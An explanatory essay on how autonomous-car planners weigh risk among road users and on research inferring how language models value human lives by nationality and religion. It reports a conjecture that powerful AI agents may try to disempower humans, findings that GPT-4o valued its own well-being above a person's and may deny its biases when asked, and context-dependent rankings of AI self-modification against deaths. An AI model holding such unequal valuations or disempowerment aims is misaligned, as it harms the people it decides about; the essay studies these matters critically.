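Making risks more equal isn't always an improvement. Suppose a car can choose among three plans that affect a passenger and a cyclist. The worst possible harm is the same in each plan, and nobody is responsible for the danger. Risks are given in thousandths.

| Plan | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost with equal weights |
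|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Plan 2 has a higher total risk than plan 1, but some people would accept that to protect the cyclist. Plan 3 also ranks above plan 1, though it is more dangerous for both people. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the weight on equality at or below half the weight on average risk, because with n road users, raising the lowest risk by a small amount x adds x/n to the average risk but subtracts 2x/n from the average difference in risk between them.

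The term for the worst harm can also make the car choose a far more dangerous path, because it ignores probability. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8, and another has a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. If only one of two road users is at risk and γ is 1, the costs are about 0.8 and 0.575, so the car takes the second path. If γ is 20, the costs are about 0.01 and 0.08, so it takes the first.

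Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users and found that both planners that considered risk lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced the most risk. But the total harm from simulated crashes to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. The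 researchers attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The lower risk scores are weak evidence by themselves, because the model that produced them also guided the planner. The simulations show that a car can take the distribution of risk into account while driving, but not that this prevents injuries.

### What the rules say about victims

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules, some of which limit what a designer may put in a cost function. Designers must program the car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.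 People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

The ban on offsetting victims against one another seems to conflict with the permission to reduce their number. A related challenge comes from Germany's constitutional court, which has ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even to save many more people on the ground. In the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission replies that the plane's passengers are real, identifiable people, whereas a car's programmers don't know who its victims will be.

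This reply is strongest when everyone is equally likely to be in any position. If a car must hit either one person or five, and someone is equally likely to be any of the six, her chance of being hit is one in six if the car hits the one and five in six if it hits the five. She therefore has good reason to agree in advance to a policy of hitting the one. Someone who only walks on the pavement has less reason to accept a policy of swerving onto it to spare five people in the road, which may be why the rule protects people who aren't involved.

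The commission doubted that programmers could settle genuine dilemmas in advance. It noted that under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. It added that a court can consider the circumstances afterwards in a way that a programmer can't build into software beforehand.

EU law combines a general test of risk with a ban on discrimination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. By that definition alone, a fleet could pass while increasing the danger to people outside its vehicles. For example, if human drivers would cause 60 deaths inside their vehicles and 40 outside, and the fleet causes 20 inside and 70 outside, total deaths fall from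 100 to 90 but deaths outside rise by three quarters. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, from a Slovak law faculty, the regulation also bars automated cars from discriminating by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. An annex to the regulation adds that protecting people outside the car must not come second to protecting those inside, so a manufacturer can't program a car to put its passengers first, even if the overall risk is low.

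### Rankings of whole populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes a more sweeping objection. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can meet certain conditions that most people find hard to deny. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. The simplest theorem he presents, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions:

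- Quality: some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group, there is some larger, worse-off group such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both to share a level of welfare in between.
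- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

These four populations show the conflict. Welfare of 1 to 3 means a life barely worth living, and 10 billion is assumed to be large enough for inequality aversion to apply.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 |
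| B | 1 million people at 101 and 10 billion at 1 |
| C | 10.001 billion people at 2 |
| D | 10.001 billion people at 3 |

B is at least as good as A by dominance addition, C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion, and D is better than C by egalitarian dominance, so D is better than A. But if A is the excellent population whose existence the quality condition guarantees, then A is at least as good as D, so no ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

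Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because their answers to a series of such comparisons will contain the same conflict. Weighing total welfare against average welfare doesn't help either, because, as Eckersley points out, a weighting that suits today's population could make the average almost irrelevant if the population grew much larger. A designer could give up one condition, as some philosophers do when they accept that a huge population of people with barely good lives can be best. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

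### Agents with uncertain objectives

Eckersley proposes making the agent's objective uncertain. One version allows the agent to treat two outcomes as incomparable, which gives up the completeness axiom. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain. If only the comparison between A and D were uncertain, the other three would still imply that D is better than A.

In another version, the agent assigns probabilities to different rankings, so it might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. With the four comparisons above, the agent must give at least one of them a 25% or greater chance of being wrong.

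The agent still has to act when its options are incomparable. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. It could also choose at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best. He admits that none of the ways to handle this is ideal. A car with 1.2 seconds left can't wait for a person's answer as a hospital's planning system can, and if it does nothing, it keeps driving.

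Uncertainty about which ranking is right also doesn't avoid the problem if the agent has a utility function for each ranking and maximises their probability-weighted average. That average is itself a utility function, so it ranks every pair of populations and must violate one of the conditions. Inverse reward design, in which an agent is unsure what its designer meant, would face the same problem if the agent simply averaged the candidate reward functions.

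Eckersley also conjectures, without proving either claim, that a powerful agent certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that an agent uncertain of its objective will do so only if others threaten a wide range of its possible objectives. Under the second conjecture, an agent unsure of its goal could still try to disempower humans if it saw their interference as a threat to nearly every goal it might have.

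### When the same people exist either way

The theorem doesn't affect a car's choice at a hidden crossing, because the argument above needs both quality and dominance addition, which compare populations of different sizes. A pedestrian who dies has still existed, so the car is comparing a longer life with a shorter one. If the same people exist whatever the car does, only inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance remain, and adding up everyone's welfare satisfies both.

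Eckersley anticipates a reply of this kind. He argues that small decisions can already violate the conditions, and that the theorems apply to measures such as the value of a statistical life and the quality-adjusted life year. The theorems do apply when an agency uses such a measure to compare policies that change how many people are born. A medical system that divides money between fertility treatment and intensive care has to make this comparison. A road death may also prevent births many years later, but an engineer can't estimate how many or how good those lives would be, and this possibility gives no clear reason to raise or lower the braking threshold. Eckersley himself considers the trade-off between time saved and accident risk a more useful subject for cars than dilemmas about whom to hit.

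Ordinary safety decisions can produce a different cycle, even when they don't affect who exists. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. Those headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept about that risk when they drive to a pharmacy for headache tablets. But five million such risks amount to five expected deaths, which seems worse than one death.

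Beckers and colleagues deny that this is a real cycle. They think people treat the familiar risk of driving as nearly zero but exaggerate the same risk when it comes from something frightening, such as a poisonous gas leak. That may explain the judgments, but an agent that copied both judgments would spend far more to prevent a death from gas than a death on the road. It seems better to give up the first claim and accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. An agent that kept that claim and added up risks correctly would have to stop those five million people from driving to the pharmacy.

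## What values do language models place on human lives?

Nobody writes a penalty for a death into a general-purpose language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was trained to predict text and then to give answers that people rated highly, so if it values some people's lives above others', that is a by-product of its training. An observer can still try to infer such values from the model's choices, much as they might infer from a car's braking how much weight it gives a death. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 23 language models and reports that GPT-4o would give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

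### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The researchers used short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt showed the model two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

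The order of the options matters because models sometimes pick the same letter whichever option it labels. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore count answering "A" in both orders as indifference, and they found that this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting. But a slight bias towards "A" would produce the same answers and could hide a weak preference, so the answers show only that GPT-4o values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000.

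To turn choices into utilities, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats an outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, rather than as a fixed number. When a language model compares x with y, it behaves as if it drew one value from each curve and picked the higher. The probability that it prefers x is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

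where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The square root is 1, and the language model prefers x 84% of the time. If both standard deviations were half as large, it would prefer x 98% of the time. A program searches for the means and standard deviations that best fit all the recorded choices.

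Like the Bradley–Terry formula, this formula measures how consistently a language model chooses an outcome, not how much better it rates that outcome. Asking about different quantities is more informative because it can show at what quantity the model's preference switches.

### From choices to exchange rates

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues asked about varying numbers of them and fitted a curve for each country:

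U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> ln N + b<sub>X</sub>

Here N is the number of lives in country X, b<sub>X</sub> is the utility of one life (because ln 1 is 0), and a<sub>X</sub> sets how fast utility rises with N. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives in each that have equal utility.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 0.5 for both countries, and that b is 0 for Japanese lives and −1.15 for US lives. One Japanese life has a utility of 0. The number of US lives with the same utility satisfies

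0.5 ln N − 1.15 = 0

so ln N = 2.3 and N is about 10. Because the two curves rise at the same rate, the exchange rate is ten to one at every quantity, and saving 1,000 Japanese people is as good as saving 10,000 Americans.

The rate depends on quantity when the curves rise at different rates. In general, M Japanese lives are worth

N = e<sup>(b<sub>J</sub> − b<sub>U</sub>)/a<sub>U</sub></sup> × M<sup>a<sub>J</sub>/a<sub>U</sub></sup>

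J stands for Japan and U for the United States. If the US curve has a = 0.6 and b = −1.38, one Japanese life is still worth ten US lives, but the ratio shrinks as the number of lives grows.

| Japanese lives | US lives of equal utility (about) | US lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 460 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 21,500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

This imaginary model ranks saving Americans higher when more than a million lives are at stake. A similar reversal appears in real rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving one Christian below saving one Buddhist, but saving 1,000 Christians above saving 1,000 Buddhists. A single ratio between the two groups would hide this reversal. Mazeika and colleagues publish one ratio for each pair, combining comparisons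 in both directions, and leave out any good whose curve fits badly.

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of people saved adds the same utility, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds as much as going from one to two. An agent that maximised expected utility on this curve would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or 100, although the gamble saves 50.5 on average. The curve also falls without limit as the number saved approaches zero. This makes saving nobody infinitely bad, so an agent can't sensibly use the curve to evaluate a rescue that might fail. The curve describes the model's answers only over the range of numbers in the questions.

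### Who comes out ahead

Besides GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio between US and Japanese lives, Mazeika and colleagues found that the model valued about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. When they measured well-being in quality-adjusted life years, it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They add that asking the model directly may produce a denial that it favours one country's people.

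*Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, a cross-post of an analysis by the blogger Arctotherium, gives more of GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality. Nigerians come first, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans, with one Nigerian life valued at about 20 American ones. Arctotherium applied a similar method to other models and found only one that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

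Zhou and Ackerman found a similar pattern in seven models. Each model's three highest-ranked outcomes about nationality involved saving 60 people from a country in Africa or Asia, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia or Bangladesh, and its three lowest involved saving one person, often from Saudi Arabia, Russia or a rich European country. The models almost always preferred saving more people from the same country to saving fewer.

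These rankings may reflect more than the value a model places on a life. Mazeika and colleagues asked which implied state of the world a model would prefer. If the outcome is that 60 people in a poor country have recovered from a terminal illness, a model might infer that the country's hospitals have improved. It could then prefer that outcome without valuing the patients more. This explanation works less well for the ratio between Christians and atheists, and the effect would have to be very strong to produce a ratio of ten to one.

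A system that allocated medicine using GPT-4o's ratio would treat one Japanese patient before nine Americans with the same illness. Switching to another supplier's model might not help a hospital much, because Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities. They suspect the similarity comes from overlapping training data.

### How consistent are the choices?

An exchange rate means little if the choices behind it contradict one another. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models and four kinds of outcome.

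Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, both when the prompt stated the odds and when the models had to work them out themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each individual candidate winning, weighted by their chances. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations with a simple statistical tool, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

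These preferences are much more consistent than those Wasson and colleagues found for moral breaches. The analysis may explain part of the difference, because Mazeika and colleagues average answers over both orders of the options and treat the remaining inconsistency as noise, which can hide contradictions. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are also often easy to rank, such as a kayak, an asteroid strike and a fall in poverty. A model could therefore show few cycles in this test but many among outcomes that are closer in value, such as deaths in different countries.

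Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predict a model's answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is far better than chance with so many paintings to choose from. However, the test covered only answers to hypothetical questions.

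### The same question inside a task

In practice, a language model usually makes such choices in the middle of some other task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Cambridge, tested whether the task affects them. In four of the contexts, one line before the two options told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and another line after the options told it to reason within that task. A fifth, neutral context had only the question. In every context the model could reason for up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before it chose.

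Five models compared 50 outcomes in six areas: human life, money, animals, powers for AI systems, world events and the AI's own preservation. Each model judged every pair ten times in each order and context, which makes 122,500 choices.

The overall ranking hardly changed across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two, where 1 means an identical order. But a correlation over 50 varied outcomes can hide large changes among a few of them. Fourteen of the outcomes involved human life (preventing one death or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions). If these 14 were adjacent in the ranking, a model could reverse their order completely and the overall correlation would still be about 0.96.

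The models ranked human-life outcomes less consistently across contexts than they ranked outcomes overall. The correlation between contexts for the human-life rankings averaged 0.88, and 0.71 for the two contexts that differed most. For Qwen3-30B, a model from China, the lowest correlation was 0.42. Across all six areas, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

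Some of the changes affected comparisons between people and machines. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated or reworded the questions, changed the punctuation and labels, or put the questions after long software logs. None of those changes made the choice part of a task. Trhlik and colleagues compared changing the task with paraphrasing in a separate experiment, in which Llama-3.3-70B judged 15 countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Changing the task altered its judgments significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. They also cite a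 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model, in which Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered only one family of models and a narrow question about the model's welfare.

The study doesn't establish whether a model's preferences change with the task or whether the model guesses what its readers want. If a model is only writing what it expects Reddit users to say, its choices there may be a poor guide to what it would do as an ambulance dispatcher. The neutral question is no better, because it produced the second most unusual rankings of the five contexts, after Reddit, and it lacks the context in which a dispatcher makes decisions.

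### Ratios of utilities

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much exchange rates varied across five contexts, using a different definition from Mazeika and colleagues'. For each pair of outcomes A and B, they divided A's mean utility by B's in each context, took the absolute value, and compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest ratio divided by smallest, median pair |
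|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The five medians average 2.47. The ratio varied by a factor of about 1.89 when the researchers compared human-life outcomes with receiving $1 million or $100 million.

A ratio of utilities needs a fixed zero point. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 3, receiving $1 million has 1, and no change has 0. Preventing the death then counts three times as much as receiving the money. Adding 1 to every utility leaves all the model's choices the same, but the utilities become 4, 2 and 1, and the ratio drops to two. Ratios could therefore differ between contexts just because the fitting program placed zero differently, so Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to 0 in every context.

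Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates don't have this problem, because they depend only on where two utility curves are equally high. Adding 1 to every utility raises both curves by the same amount, so the rate stays at ten US lives for one Japanese life. The 2.47-fold variation therefore doesn't show how far that rate would move. The changes in rank among human-life outcomes are better evidence that it would move, since a change in the order of regions is a change in the model's preferences about which lives to save.

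Setting "no change" to zero also makes every ratio depend on that one outcome. Suppose a model's utility for "no change" rose by 0.5 when it was writing a news article, and its other utilities stayed the same. Resetting "no change" to 0 would lower the utility of preventing a death from 3 to 2.5 and that of $1 million from 1 to 0.5. The ratio would rise from three to five, although the difference would still be 2. Small shifts in utility also change a ratio greatly when its denominator is close to zero. This probably explains why, on average across the models, the ratio for one pair in 20 varied more than 38-fold.

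Trhlik and colleagues describe the 1.89-fold variation as a near doubling of the money value of a life. That would follow only if twice as much money had twice the utility. Suppose instead that $1 million has a utility of 1 and each tenfold increase adds 0.5. A life with a utility of 1.5 is then worth $10 million, and a life with a utility of 2 is worth $100 million. The ratio of the life's utility to that of $1 million rises by a third, while the life's dollar value rises tenfold. Logarithmic curves fit utility well for many of the goods in Mazeika and colleagues' study, so the change in dollars may be much larger than 1.89-fold.

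### Preferences that don't motivate

A model might have orderly preferences that don't affect how it works. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. The outcomes were policies, or the rescue of animals or of people of a given nationality or religion. Three other language models then compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

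If the models tried harder for outcomes they preferred, the texts they wrote for those outcomes should have won more often. Those texts won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers ran the same comparisons with other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Share won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
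| A direct appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could notice. Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out some other explanations. A larger gap in utility between two outcomes didn't reliably produce a larger difference in essay quality. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help. A very small effect remains possible, because the interval runs up to 53.6% and more than half of the comparisons ended in a tie.

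However, the models wrote worse when their success would fund something harmful that developers had probably trained them to avoid, so the promised outcome could affect their work. The finer ranking from the forced choices had no visible effect. Every prompt also told the model to focus solely on the task and not to mention the sponsor, which may have encouraged it to ignore the prize.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of desires that drive behaviour elsewhere. This is fair as a conclusion about effort, at least for the models they tested, which didn't include the most advanced ones because of the cost. But a preference can matter without affecting effort. A human translator may care a great deal which charity receives her fee and still translate equally well for either. If someone asked her to choose the charity, her preference would decide where the money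 went.

An ambulance dispatcher's choice is like choosing the charity, because an agent can favour a patient by picking them first, without working harder for them. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test choices that affect people in this way, but they describe a study from the same year by Slama and colleagues. It found that models' donation advice and refusals of requests matched the models' preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Someone who follows such advice gives money to one group instead of another, so a model's preferences can affect people even when they don't change how hard it works.

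A more direct test would put a model in charge of a simulated emergency service and vary only the patients' nationality. If the ten-to-one rate found for GPT-4o applied there, the model would send its only ambulance to one Japanese patient rather than to a crash with nine injured Americans. If it chose the nine, the rate would describe its behaviour in that job poorly, even if it predicted one-letter answers well. Repeating the test with other tasks would show whether the result depended on context.

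### Retraining towards a simulated assembly

Developers who dislike a model's inferred utilities can try to change them. Mazeika and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly as the target. A real assembly brings together a representative sample of people to deliberate on a difficult issue. For each choice between two outcomes, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, simulated six citizens, and each voted for one outcome. The citizens' ages, occupations, incomes and other details came from US census data.

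The researchers then trained the small model to reproduce the votes. If a share p of the citizens chose A, the training minimised

−p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B". This is smallest when P(A) equals p, so if five citizens out of six chose A, the model learned to answer "A" about 83% of the time. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

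After training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its utilities for political policies also became visibly less biased. In open questions like the one about the paintings, it chose its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, and the researchers consider this tendency mostly preserved.

The rise in agreement shows that training can change a model's answers to forced choices, but the test wasn't very demanding. The 10,196 training questions and 2,550 test questions used the same 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. Most test questions must have been new pairs of outcomes that the model had already seen in training. The change in political bias is better evidence that the training had wider effects.

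The assembly is also a rough stand-in for public opinion. With only six votes, chance matters a lot. If 60% of the simulated population preferred A, six random citizens would produce a majority for A only 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and a majority for B 18% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned every citizen to one of the two main US parties. Their prompt told the larger model not to assume far-left views for Democrats and not to assume moderate views for Republicans, which may have influenced the votes. Because one model played all the citizens, any tendency it had to undervalue some people's lives could have passed into the target.

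Even a perfectly simulated assembly might value lives unequally, since a sample of Americans might favour Americans. A developer who wants equal value could train the model directly to choose either option with 50% probability when both save the same number of people, and to strongly prefer the option that saves more people otherwise. The developer would then have to test the model on practical tasks as well as direct questions, because Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that a model could value lives equally when answering a neutral question but unequally when writing a news article.
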